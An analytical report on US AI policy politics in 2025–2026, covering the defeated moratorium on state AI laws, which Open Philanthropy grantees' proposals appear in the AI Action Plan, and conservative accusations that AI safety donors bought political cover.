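Republicans in Congress tried to impose a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The House passed it as part of Trump's budget bill. The Senate Commerce Committee released its own version on June 5, which tied the moratorium to $500 million in broadband money, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the provision, then passed the rest of the bill 51–50, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie. Inside Privacy reports that the House approved the amended bill 218–214 on July 3 and that Trump signed it the next day.

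Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn. DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025) recounts that a draft executive order leaked on November 20 and that the White House apparently paused it while Congress once more failed to pass a moratorium. Trump signed the order on December 11.

The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gave the attorney general 30 days to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It gave the commerce secretary 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws, and states with laws on that list could lose some of their federal broadband money. It also told Trump's advisers to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state rules, but it did not cancel any state law by itself.

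### Comparing the grantees' proposals with the Action Plan

The White House received 10,068 public comments on the Action Plan, according to the Open Source Initiative. Anyone could send one, so a comment is not evidence of access to the administration. If a group's proposal also appears in the plan, that is some evidence that the administration adopted it, but the administration could have taken the idea from someone else or had it already.

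Just Security lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among those who commented. Massoglia thinks much of the plan echoes industry lobbyists, and reports that OpenAI alone spent more than $1.7 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2025. She also writes that the plan sidesteps AI safety, which is too strong, because the plan includes tests of whether AI models could help someone build weapons and research on how to control AI systems.

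Open Philanthropy's grantees also wrote with the Trump administration in mind. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group, grouped its 26 recommendations under the three goals in Trump's January order: national security, human flourishing and economic competitiveness. A match between a grantee's proposal and administration policy is more convincing evidence of influence when the proposal is specific and AI companies had little reason to ask for it.

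Three research groups that Open Philanthropy funded also sent detailed proposals: the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the Institute for Progress (IFP, 2025) and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Chilukuri, Depp and colleagues (2025) wrote *The Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan* for CNAS. IAPS submitted *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025).

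| Proposal | Groups that asked for it | In the Action Plan? | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build data centers faster | IFP, ARI, CNAS | Yes | AI companies and Trump's energy policy |
| Have a federal office test models for security risks | IFP, IAPS, ARI | Yes, through CAISI | The office already existed |
| Fund research on how models reach their outputs | IFP, IAPS | Yes | The military wants predictable systems |
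| Verify where exported chips are | IFP, IAPS | Agencies should "explore" it | A bill in Congress |
| Screen orders for synthetic DNA | ARI, CNAS | Yes, for federally funded research | A 2024 federal framework |
| Restrict sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China | IFP, IAPS | No | – |
| Attract more AI researchers from abroad | IFP, CNAS | No | – |
| Protect whistleblowers at AI companies | ARI | No | – |

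The proposals that succeeded mostly helped the government understand AI or companies build it. The administration left out whistleblower protections, which would have constrained US developers, and limits on the H20 chip, which would have cost an American chipmaker sales.

### Security institutes and RAND

CNAS had an agenda that a Republican administration could use. Besides the measures in the table, Chilukuri and colleagues asked for faster military adoption of AI and a strategy for promoting American AI abroad, and the White House included both. They also wanted the government to remove censorship from openly available Chinese models. The White House chose a weaker version, in which CAISI would test Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points.

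The plan leaves out CNAS experts' proposals for regular talks with China about AI security and for a council of presidential advisers on AI, modeled on an earlier one for bioethics. CNAS takes no institutional positions and does not lobby, so it depends on officials choosing to listen to its individual experts.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) also sent recommendations, grouped under three goals: keeping the US lead in AI, competing with China, and gaining AI's benefits while limiting its risks. Its call for more federal spending on AI research is too common to trace, because many universities and companies want the same thing.

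RAND's influence is easier to see, because other grantees built on its work. A RAND report had defined numbered security levels for protecting a model's weights, the learned numbers needed to copy it. At level 4, a data center can withstand routine attacks from the most capable state hackers. Institute for Progress staff wrote that no AI training center had reached level 4, and wanted the Defense Department to build one that did as a pilot. IAPS asked for federal standards equivalent to levels 4 and 5.

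The White House then called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centers, to help them resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors". It limited the proposal to military and intelligence use and did not mention RAND or its security levels. But it suggested that federally funded research centers help write the standards. RAND runs several of these centers, so the work could give it access to the officials in charge.

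This looks like partial adoption of RAND's approach. Open Philanthropy funded RAND, IFP and IAPS, so their agreement is less impressive than it seems. An official who heard the same advice from all three might have mistaken it for three independent opinions.

### The Institute for Progress

IFP is a nonpartisan think tank that promotes faster scientific and industrial progress. Caleb Watney, who joined Coefficient Giving in 2026, co-founded it. By funding IFP, Open Philanthropy gained a grantee that could talk to Republicans about building things before raising the dangers of AI.

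Its main proposal was for "Special Compute Zones", areas where companies could quickly build data centers that use at least five gigawatts of power. The government would offer federal land, faster permits and help with financing, and would make more use of categorical exclusions, which exempt certain kinds of project from a full environmental review. Institute for Progress staff pointed out that agencies can adopt one another's exclusions, and the White House recommended that they do so for data centers.

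IFP, however, had proposed giving companies these benefits only if they committed to protecting their models from foreign spies. It argued that a company that spends heavily on security risks falling behind competitors that don't, so the government should make security worth paying for. The White House offered the land and faster permits without that condition. Its "security guardrails" for data centers concern foreign-made components, and it proposed to help companies guard against theft without requiring them to do so.

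IFP's proposals and White House policy match more closely on interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs. IFP wanted a research effort as ambitious as the Human Genome Project and suggested that defense agencies coordinate it. The White House assigned the work to the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), working with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. IFP and the White House both argued that the military can't safely rely on systems whose behavior it can't predict. DARPA had already funded research on explainable AI in Trump's first term, so officials may have arrived at the idea without IFP.

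IFP also wanted the AI Safety Institute to concentrate on national security, and the administration roughly did this when it turned the institute into CAISI. IFP's staff had suggested that the institute report directly to senior security officials, but it stayed in the Commerce Department.

In April, the Institute for Progress (IFP) launched a website that sorted the public's recommendations for the Action Plan, which it announced in *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025). After the White House released all 10,068 comments, IFP added an analysis of every one. The website would clearly have been useful to anyone drafting the plan, but that doesn't prove they used it.

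### The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy

In April 2025, with Republicans newly in power, Open Philanthropy recommended $11,510,081 over two years for IAPS, a nonpartisan research group. This was about 14 times the group's earlier grant of $828,049 and nearly 12 times the total FAI had received.

The group's comment on the Action Plan is dated March 14, too early for the grant to have paid for it. The grant could pay for follow-up work, when agencies had to decide how to act on the plan's brief instructions.

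The IFP proposal with the best claim to having been adopted concerns the location of AI chips. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, but smugglers can buy them through other countries. One exception let a foreign company order up to 1,700 advanced chips without a license. IFP calculated that smugglers with 60 shell companies could use it to collect about 100,000 chips, enough for one of the largest data centers then under construction.

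IAPS wanted the government to study a way to check a chip's location. A trusted server sends a message to the chip and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most about 1,500 kilometers away. If the server were close to the chip's supposed location in Malaysia, a chip in Beijing could not pass the test.

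A White House plan asked agencies to explore location verification with the industry. Onni Aarne, a consultant to IAPS, said that he and a colleague had written the first full report on the idea a year earlier. Chip companies had little reason to request a new check on their own products, so industry lobbying probably doesn't explain why the plan included the idea.

The White House may have taken the idea of chip security from Congress, where members of both parties were backing a Chip Security Act. Those members may have learned of it from IAPS or from CNAS, which had published a report on the subject by Aarne, Caleb Withers and a third co-author in January 2024. Withers also worked on CNAS's comment to the White House. Open Philanthropy's grantees very likely helped spread the idea, though no single group can be credited with it.

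The White House also wanted intelligence agencies to help catch chip smugglers and proposed a center for sharing information about threats to AI systems. IAPS had made similar requests. It was less successful in seeking a council to assess sudden AI emergencies, and its staff complained that the White House asked for little transparency from American developers in the plan.

The groups lost more clearly on the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. IFP and IAPS both wanted to restrict it, and IFP warned that it ran finished models about 20% faster than the more powerful H100. Shortly before the Action Plan came out, the administration reversed its position and decided to let Nvidia sell the H20 in China. The argument for the sales was that Chinese companies should depend on American technology. Open Philanthropy had spent a decade funding security experts partly because officials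 listened to them about China, but their expertise did not prevent this decision.

Even the successful proposals led to few immediate results. Jenny Marron, policy director at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), noted that the first three executive orders to accompany the plan dealt only with promoting and speeding up American AI, not with the plan's security measures. IAPS staff counted 17 mentions of CAISI in the plan, but Congress had not given the office a permanent legal basis, and it lacked the money for its new tasks. The Commerce Department bureau that polices chip exports was also waiting for Congress to approve a larger budget.

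### Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Horizon fellows

ARI's clearest match with the Action Plan is on biosecurity. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has requested part of a dangerous virus. ARI wanted to keep and strengthen the Biden administration's 2024 federal framework for these checks. The Trump White House chose to extend this safety measure. It recommended that institutions with federal research funding buy only from suppliers that screen both orders and customers, and it wanted enforcement instead of voluntary promises. CNAS had also asked for better screening, so ARI was probably one of several groups that did.

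ARI had also suggested that the government require AI developers seeking federal contracts to show that their models had strong safeguards against helping anyone make biological or other weapons of mass destruction. The White House proposed using the same method for another problem, by buying language models only from developers that keep them free of "top-down ideological bias".

ARI also wanted to preserve Biden's rule on the worldwide spread of AI chips, but the Trump administration abandoned it that spring. ARI had slightly more success with its proposal for confidential reporting of dangerous behavior by AI systems. The White House planned for government and industry to share information about security flaws, but did not create the broader channel ARI had described.

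Congress was a more natural audience for ARI, which fought the moratorium there. Its vice president of communications, Chris MacKenzie, said Republican senator Josh Hawley had been among the first lawmakers to want the provision removed.

Horizon fellows gave Open Philanthropy's network another route into Congress, including Republican offices. A fellow can explain a technical question to a senator minutes before a vote, access that no outside group has. It is nearly impossible to trace whether offices adopt fellows' advice, since the advice is private and fellows work under senior aides. Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the two Republican senators known to have hosted fellows in 2023, were not prominent in the fight over the moratorium.

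Placing outside experts in government remained politically awkward. Cara Labrador of IAPS proposed expanding the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets agencies borrow staff, so that agencies could bring in experts from companies during a crisis. Some of the appointments that Ted Cruz had attacked in 2024 were made under this law. The White House suggested only that agencies lend AI specialists to one another.

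### The Foundation for American Innovation without Open Philanthropy

FAI grew closer to the people making AI policy. Dean Ball, who drafted much of the Action Plan as a White House adviser, joined FAI as a senior fellow after he left the government in August 2025. His choice of employer suggests that people from Trump's White House felt comfortable at FAI. But the plan is not evidence that FAI wrote the administration's policy, because Ball was not on its staff when he worked on the plan.

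FAI's priorities were also broader than the AI safety work Open Philanthropy had funded. In a letter to supporters, the Foundation for American Innovation (2026) described its work as strengthening national security, improving American governance and keeping the country at the forefront of technology. It had recently launched a legal project, Frontier Legal Defense. The keynote speakers for its 2026 gala included the chief technology officer of Palantir, a large defense contractor.

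The largest known contribution to FAI from a donor concerned about catastrophic risk was Jaan Tallinn's $777,000 in general support in 2025.

Open Philanthropy might have gained little by continuing to fund FAI, since FAI could have earned the same standing with the same staff. But Open Philanthropy wanted a trusted adviser on the right, and it funded FAI for a year, then stopped just before FAI became most useful in that role.

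### Who defeated the moratorium

The 99–1 vote makes the Senate look more united than it was. Cruz voted to remove the moratorium he had championed, MeriTalk reported. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep it. By then the provision was clearly going to lose, and few senators wanted to be on record defending it.

White House advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks, a fierce critic of AI safety funders, supported the moratorium. It was also the top priority of large technology companies such as Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025).

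Republicans held 53 of the Senate's 100 seats, so the outcome depended on a few of them. Woolf, in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, names Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson among the rebels. If only those three had joined all 47 Democrats, an amendment to remove the moratorium would have failed on a 50–50 tie, but a fourth Republican vote would have passed it.

Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee became that additional vote. She had negotiated a compromise with Cruz that would have shortened the moratorium to five years and exempted some kinds of state law. She abandoned the deal after Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and other populists complained to her office. She and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, then introduced the amendment to remove the moratorium. Other Republicans may also have been ready to rebel, so the margin may not have been as thin as this count suggests.

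Blackburn said the compromise could still let technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She wanted Congress to pass protections for children and privacy before it blocked state laws. Axios (2025) reported that other Republicans thought their states already had valuable AI laws, or worried about losing popular internet grants.

State officials had similar objections. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the Republican governor of Arkansas, wrote congressional leaders a letter that 16 other governors signed. The governors supported Trump's budget and his goal of American dominance in AI, but opposed losing their power to protect citizens. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, worried about losing a new state law on children and AI. The Texas legislature meets only every two years, so it could not have responded quickly.

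Some of the opposition was religious. A group of Christian ministers had written to the White House in May asking for caution, though they said they did not want AI to slow down. Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's podcast, called it blasphemous to try to build something greater than the human mind. Few of these arguments resemble Open Philanthropy's case for preventing catastrophe, but they persuaded people its usual grantees would have struggled to reach.

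None of the conservative opponents named here is listed in Open Philanthropy's published AI policy grants through 2024. Many are senators and governors, who do not receive charitable grants. Some of the advocates around them could have received later or unpublished grants, or money from other donors whom Open Philanthropy advised. Still, the public record through 2024 gives little reason to think Open Philanthropy created this opposition.

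ARI is the clearest link between Open Philanthropy and the moratorium's defeat. Opposition grew only after the House had passed the bill, and Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said she had voted for it without knowing that it contained the moratorium. An organized lobby can help in that situation by reading the bill and warning the people who would object. ARI was well placed to do that, but the governors, Bannon and Hawley all had their own platforms and their own reasons to object. Conservative opposition was probably decisive, and the moratorium would probably have failed even without ARI.

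The defeat kept nearly 100 state AI laws in force. It was the most important result of 2025 that any Open Philanthropy grantee had worked for. It depended on allies who had no obligations to the funder and were free to disagree about which state laws were worth keeping.

The difference began to matter when preemption returned in November. In *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025), Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies said that Trump needed to hear from religious Americans, workers, and the pro-family and child-safety movement. In a concession that fits this pressure, Trump's December order barred his advisers from overriding state protections for children in the federal law they were to draft.

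The order contains no such exemption for state laws about catastrophic risk, such as New York's RAISE Act, which sets safety standards for AI developers. It told the commerce secretary to look for state laws that force developers to disclose information in ways that might violate the Constitution. It also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state ones. Disclosure requirements for AI companies were among the main policies that Open Philanthropy's grantees wanted.

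## Reopened funding and the charge of conservative cover, 2025–2026

Good Ventures became more willing to fund conservative AI policy groups three months after the Senate removed the moratorium on state AI laws. On October 1, 2025, Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures would consider a wider range of right-of-center work, case by case. The announcement came fifteen months after the exit grant to the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) and more than eight months after Republicans took control of both the White House and Congress.

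It was no longer obvious that conservative partners would protect the funder from attack. Over the next year, Trump's allies accused AI safety donors of using conservatives as a disguise.

### What changed in October 2025

Open Philanthropy posted the news as an update to its 2024 announcement of the cuts. Good Ventures was now willing to support research on whether digital minds deserve moral concern. It was more cautious about right-of-center AI policy, where it would judge each recommendation separately until staff could develop clearer rules.

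Staff did not consider this a large change. They were working with more donors besides Good Ventures, and expected to find money for the most promising proposals whether or not Good Ventures wanted to fund them. Luke Muehlhauser had said in 2024 that Good Ventures did not refuse everything on the right, and the phrase "a wider range" implies the same.

Case-by-case review helps a group that already exists and has a proposal ready. It is less useful to a Republican aide deciding whether to quit a job and start a group, because the aide still can't tell which kinds of conservative work the main donor will fund. In the 2024 discussion, Dustin Moskovitz accepted Oliver Habryka's impression that Moskovitz's decisions were having a chilling effect, and promised to reduce it if he could. Clear rules about what is eligible would reduce that effect more than a general willingness to consider proposals.

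Since the update, no Open Philanthropy grant to a right-of-center AI policy group has been made public. Fourteen months is long enough for several grant investigations, which suggests that any such funding has been small, unpublished, or paid by other donors. Open Philanthropy's policy of not publishing a few politically sensitive grants makes this harder to judge.

### From Open Philanthropy to Coefficient Giving

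Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on November 18, 2025. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) explains that many outsiders saw Open Philanthropy as synonymous with Good Ventures, which was becoming less accurate as the organization advised more donors. "Co" refers to collaboration, and "efficient" to cost-effectiveness.

People had also confused the old name with better-known ones. According to *Big news from Open Philanthropy Coefficient Giving today*, some journalists thought the organization's staff worked for OpenAI, and some potential grantees thought they came from the Open Society Foundations. The second mistake would have been awkward with conservatives, because George Soros, a frequent target of the American right, founded the Open Society Foundations. But the organization did not give politics as a reason for changing its name.

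Open Philanthropy's leaders began exploring a new name in February 2025 and showed staff the new name in October. The attack from the White House described below came in November, so it can't have prompted the name change.

The "Open" in Open Philanthropy originally referred partly to its unusual transparency. In its early years it published notes from nearly every conversation with an expert, a practice that Coefficient Giving said "didn't scale well". On the new website, each fund lists its own featured grants instead of sharing one central database, and names the donors who agree to be identified. This may be easier for new donors to read, but it makes counting conservative grantees less convenient.

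### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, was already attacking AI safety advocates that October, accusing Anthropic of spreading fear to win regulations that would burden smaller companies. The same week, OpenAI defended its subpoenas to nonprofits that had criticized it, saying it wanted to know who funded them. Zeff (2025) reports in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* that many nonprofit leaders would speak only anonymously because they feared retaliation against their groups.

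In November Sacks blamed American distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" and called its funding "propaganda money". *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that he cited work by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a technology and culture researcher. She had mapped hundreds of groups that promote strict regulation of advanced AI or a halt to its development. She traced much of their funding to Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the FTX exchange. She put their combined spending at more than $1 billion and named Open Philanthropy as by far the largest donor.

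Sacks also cited polling in which 83% of respondents in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

The spending figure is believable, since Open Philanthropy committed $519 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding for 2024 and 2025 alone. But funding technical research is different from funding a publicity campaign, and the polling doesn't show what the money achieved, because China and the United States differ in many ways that could affect how people answer a question about AI. To show that donors changed American opinion, Sacks would at least have needed to show that opinion shifted after they started spending.

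Americans' fears did not closely match the donors' concerns either. Matthew Adelstein, a college student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worried about cheating, bias and job loss. Zeff cites a study that found voters more concerned about job losses and deepfakes than about catastrophe.

The donors Weiss-Blatt grouped together also made independent choices. Tallinn increased his support for FAI after Open Philanthropy ended its own, which is hard to explain if one network was directing both donors.

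An Open Philanthropy spokesperson told Roytburg that AI could speed up science and economic growth but also posed risks that leaders "across the political spectrum" recognized. The organization supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage them. "Nonpartisan" fairly described its grantees' declared politics, but the word would not persuade anyone who thinks officially nonpartisan groups are Democratic in practice. Listing conservative grantees would have been a stronger answer, but Open Philanthropy could have named only one, and it had stopped funding that group.

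### The Bull Moose Project's $43 billion

The Bull Moose Project, an advocacy group that wants policy to put "America First", published the most ambitious version of the charge in late April 2026. *The $43 Billion Machine* adds $5.9 billion that donors had already spent to $37.8 billion that they had pledged, so about 86% of its headline figure was money they had not yet given.

The pledges depend heavily on Anthropic's seven co-founders, who have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. The value of the pledges will rise and fall with the company's share price. A pledge to give also does not commit anyone to fund politics or follow Coefficient Giving's advice.

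Coefficient Giving's grants account for $3.9 billion, about two thirds of the money already spent. Most of the work it is best known for has little to do with either party. It lists a malaria vaccine, farm animal campaigns and efforts to reduce lead poisoning among the things it has funded. Yet Buzzetti, in *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report on the Pervasive Influence of Effective Altruists*, describes the whole amount spent, rounded up to $6 billion, as spending "in support of Democrats and left-wing causes".

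The political donations are much smaller, at $611 million. The Bull Moose Project attributes $135 million of this to Moskovitz and Coefficient Giving without clearly separating the two, although Moskovitz donates to campaigns in his own name. The amount is plausible given the totals others have reported for him and Cari Tuna. If it is right, other donors gave more than three quarters of the $611 million.

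The Bull Moose Project groups Moskovitz with LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and Bankman-Fried, whose company collapsed in 2022, though the four don't form an obvious group. Donations by the other three are no evidence of how Coefficient Giving chooses a think tank.

The most quoted figure, 99.8%, has appeared with three different meanings. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes the New York Post's version.

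| Where it appeared | Whose donations | What 99.8% refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Bull Moose Project's summary | The whole donor class | Share of $611 million that went to Democrats |
| Buzzetti's press release | Anthropic's founders, board and employees | Share of their political donations that went to Democrats |
| New York Post | The donor network | Share of recipient candidates who are Democrats |

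The share of money that goes to Democrats can differ widely from the share of recipients who are Democrats. Someone who gives $998,000 to one Democrat and $1,000 each to two Republicans has sent 99.8% of the money to Democrats, although two of the three candidates are Republicans. About $1.2 million went to recipients other than Democrats if the summary is right, but if the press release is right, the figure does not describe Moskovitz's giving.

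Correcting the arithmetic would do little for Coefficient Giving's reputation among Republicans. Moskovitz's political donations have gone overwhelmingly to Democrats, and a Republican aide can draw a conclusion from that without knowing the exact share.

The Bull Moose Project also claimed that the movement had hired half a dozen lobbyists and firms with Republican connections "to provide them cover". The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) quotes the project's conclusion that the staff, donors and policy agenda remained overwhelmingly Democratic.

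It is reasonable to ask about the composition of the staff, and a commenter sympathetic to AI safety had proposed much the same test in 2024. But anyone who wants a hearing from a Republican Congress has an ordinary reason to hire lobbyists whom Republicans know. Showing that the lobbyists were cover would take other evidence, such as instructions to hide who was paying or signs that Republican hires had no say over what they promoted.

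Buzzetti also said the same organizations had "blocked the hiring of Republicans". Both accusations could be true if a group kept Republicans off its staff and hired them only as outside lobbyists. But taken together, they mean that almost no hiring decision would count in a group's favor.

### The origins of Humans First

Humans First, a group that campaigns against AI companies, is the best available test of the charge of conservative cover. AI safety advocates set it up and looked for conservatives to help lead it, and outsiders can trace some of its funding.

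Humans First grew out of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that researches AI risk and has a lobbying arm. Two of the center's leaders, Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang, met Joe Allen of Steve Bannon's podcast in 2025. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* gives the fullest account of what followed. Allen said they began discussing Humans First that summer, though he had already been using the phrase to describe his own views. He didn't share their belief that AI might destroy humanity, but he thought their warnings could help start a popular movement.

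Zhang and a colleague, Arunim Agarwal, incorporated the group in California in January 2026. According to a Fox News review quoted in *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (Curtis, 2026), the incorporation records list employees of the center as the group's first staff.

The center also asked other advocates to suggest someone to lead a conservative wing. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Tea Party organizer who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, suggested Amy Kremer. She had led national bus tours for the Tea Party and helped organize the rally that preceded the Capitol riot on January 6, 2021. Alexander McCoy, who had organized events for Kamala Harris, led a progressive wing.

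Humans First began holding public events in March as a nonpartisan group. About 75 people came to one in a Manhattan church, according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*. Half an hour into the meeting, Sacks shared an essay attacking the group. His post drew more than 21 million views, and Elon Musk called the essay "troubling".

*Astroturf and EA Dollars*, Jordan Schachtel's essay in The Dossier, argued that effective altruists had built a fake grassroots movement to persuade conservatives to support AI regulation, and that the group's website did not mention its founders. Schachtel was not neutral. Transformer identifies him as a policy adviser to Innovation Council Action, and the related Innovation Council promotes Trump's AI Action Plan.

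A month after the church meeting, Humans First relaunched as a conservative group with Kremer as its chair. She told the Washington Examiner that left and right "operate in completely different ways" and that the joint organization therefore could not work. Transformer concluded that criticism from the right had also played a significant part in the split. Allen, who wanted to avoid any party label, left the group. McCoy helped turn the progressive wing into a separate organization and then left as well.

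### Open Philanthropy's connection to Humans First

Open Philanthropy gave the Center for AI Safety more than $10.5 million between November 2022 and early 2024, according to Transformer. The Dossier puts the total at more than $12 million. The center later lent Humans First its start-up money, one of the group's organizers told NBC News in March. By that summer Kremer had not repaid the loan, and she declined to say how large it was.

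Kremer denied any link to Moskovitz. "We have not taken any money from him," she told the Washington Examiner. She said he had not donated to the center for several years, and that Humans First had separated from it before she joined.

Her first claim fits the public evidence, which contains no direct grant from Open Philanthropy or Good Ventures to Humans First. Her claim about timing is also plausible, although "several years" may overstate the gap, since the grants in Transformer's total ran until about two years before she spoke. Humans First was less separate from the center than she implied. It had been a legal entity since January, but the center's staff had created it and helped recruit her, and it still owed the center money months later.

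Nobody outside the center can tell whether any of Moskovitz's money went into the loan, because a charity's general funds mix donations from many sources. Tallinn's fund, for example, had supported the center's advocacy arm. One can say only that Open Philanthropy helped build the organization that later made the loan. The talks with Allen began more than a year after the latest grants in Transformer's total, so Open Philanthropy is very unlikely to have made those grants to create a conservative front.

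The group's positions are better evidence of who controls it. In May, more than 60 Trump allies, including Bannon, signed its letter asking the president to have the government approve dangerous AI systems before companies deploy them. Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026) quotes the letter's complaint about "unelected elites" experimenting on the public. The tone is Kremer's, but the request resembles the licensing plan that Jeff Alstott of RAND circulated in 2023.

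Humans First then turned to data centers and helped stage protests against them around the country in July. Three of Open Philanthropy's grantees had asked the Trump administration to help companies build data centers faster.

In October the group published an "America First AI Policy" that included export controls and visa restrictions, according to Gold (2026), in *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*. Open Philanthropy's grantees had also pressed for export controls, but several of them had wanted to attract more AI researchers from abroad. If the donor network was writing Kremer's platform, it was therefore contradicting several of its own think tanks on immigration.

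Conservative critics kept looking for signs that the relaunch was fake. In *Fake MAGA?*, Berrien points out that Humans First used Action Network, an organizing platform that markets itself to progressives. Curtis notes that Green Party members had organized some of the July protests. Both facts are awkward for a group that calls itself conservative, but opposition to data centers crosses party lines. At a protest in New Jersey, Transformer met Democrats, Republicans and people unhappy with both parties, most of whom knew little about Humans First beyond its name.

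Schachtel was therefore right that people from the AI safety movement founded Humans First and went looking for conservative leaders. He did not show that they controlled it after Kremer took over. She hired veterans of Trump's campaigns and first administration, and the group adopted positions that few of Coefficient Giving's usual grantees would endorse. The unpaid loan could give the center some influence over the group, but nobody has produced evidence that the center exerted any.

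### More exposés of the network

In July 2026, Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic Altruism* reported that six grantmakers aligned with effective altruism had spent $1.25 billion in 2025. Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion that year across all its causes, so if it was one of the six, the total includes a great deal of money for health and animal welfare. The follow-up, *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers* (2026), estimated that well over $100 billion in shares promised to philanthropy could become available once the large AI companies went public.

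Senior officials joined in that September. The Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth criticized the movement's "sanctimonious rhetoric". *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which about 70% of effective altruists leaned left, which makes them an easy target for a Republican administration.

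Forlini reports that public hostility to AI appeared to grow during the campaign, and cites a poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. But a conservative group deciding whether to accept Coefficient Giving's money now had to consider what the Pentagon might say about it.

In October the Stanford Review, a conservative student publication, investigated *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter in which 1,300 AI company employees asked the government to slow the development of automated AI research. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026) connected the two nonprofits that had supported the letter, Guidelight and Encode, to effective altruism through their donors and their leaders' careers. One Guidelight leader, for instance, advised a forecasting institute that gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving.

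Each connection may be accurate, but together they show only that these people move in the same circles. A small field with one dominant funder will produce many such chains even if nobody coordinates anything, because almost anyone with ten years' experience has worked for a Coefficient Giving grantee or advised one. To establish the "premeditated effort" that Wang alleged, one would want planning documents or messages that predate the events it supposedly exploited.

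Wang also noted that the Democrat and the Republican who sponsored two AI bills introduced in July had both accepted donations from Anthropic. These donations are relevant to the company's influence, but they are hard to reconcile with the claim that the network serves one party.

### Why either choice looks partisan

If Coefficient Giving funds no conservatives, critics can point to its grants and its donors' politics and call it an arm of the Democratic Party. Funding some lets the same critics say that it is buying political cover.

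Within a few months, critics accused Humans First of including conservatives for show when it was a nonpartisan coalition, and of faking its conservatism after it relaunched as a conservative organization. According to Transformer, the relaunch if anything intensified the criticism.

A single grant to a conservative group is weak evidence of whether a funder is seeking political cover, because a funder that sincerely wants both parties to understand AI risk would make the same grant. The two would behave differently afterward. A funder seeking cover would prefer small grants, well-known names and partners who cause no trouble, while one that wanted a lasting conservative institution would offer several years of general support and tolerate public disagreement.

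Open Philanthropy's record with FAI only partly fits either description. The grants were small and restricted, but the second came after FAI's director had publicly criticized effective altruism. It would also be strange for a funder looking for conservative cover to end support just before Republicans took power.

The bind is less severe than the loudest critics suggest. Transformer found the criticism of Humans First mostly on X and in private conversations in Washington. Sacks attacked the group to an audience of millions in March, but more than 60 Trump allies signed its letter two months later. Kremer's long record of loyalty to Trump probably mattered more to them than where the group's start-up money came from. A new think tank without a famous conservative in charge would have less protection from such attacks.

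### What disclosure could do

The question of the loan is the easiest to settle, because Humans First or the Center for AI Safety could publish its size, date and repayment terms in one sentence. As a hypothetical example, if the center had lent $100,000 and the group had raised another $1 million by itself, the center's leverage would be modest. If the center had lent $1 million and the group had raised only $100,000, critics would have good reason to ask who controlled the group.

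Coefficient Giving could do something similar for right-of-center grants by publishing the donor, the amount, any restrictions, and whether it has a say over the group's staff or positions. Open Philanthropy came close to this in 2016, when it published its budget and reasons for funding Pat Nolan's prison reform project, including the hope of winning Republican support. A hostile reader could call that an admission of seeking conservative cover, but could not easily accuse Open Philanthropy of hiding it.

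Journalism offers a simpler model, which is being open about who pays. Coefficient Giving is the main funder of Transformer, which has published both the detailed profile of Humans First and Hashim's analysis of the 2026 midterms. Transformer discloses this funding in the profile, next to its account of Moskovitz's money, so readers can decide how much to discount what follows.

Disclosing its funders can hurt a group. Encode lists its financial supporters, and Wang used that list to connect Encode to effective altruism. The nonprofit leaders who asked Zeff for anonymity had seen OpenAI send subpoenas to groups like theirs. A conservative organization could lose allies over a grant that a university would be proud to announce.

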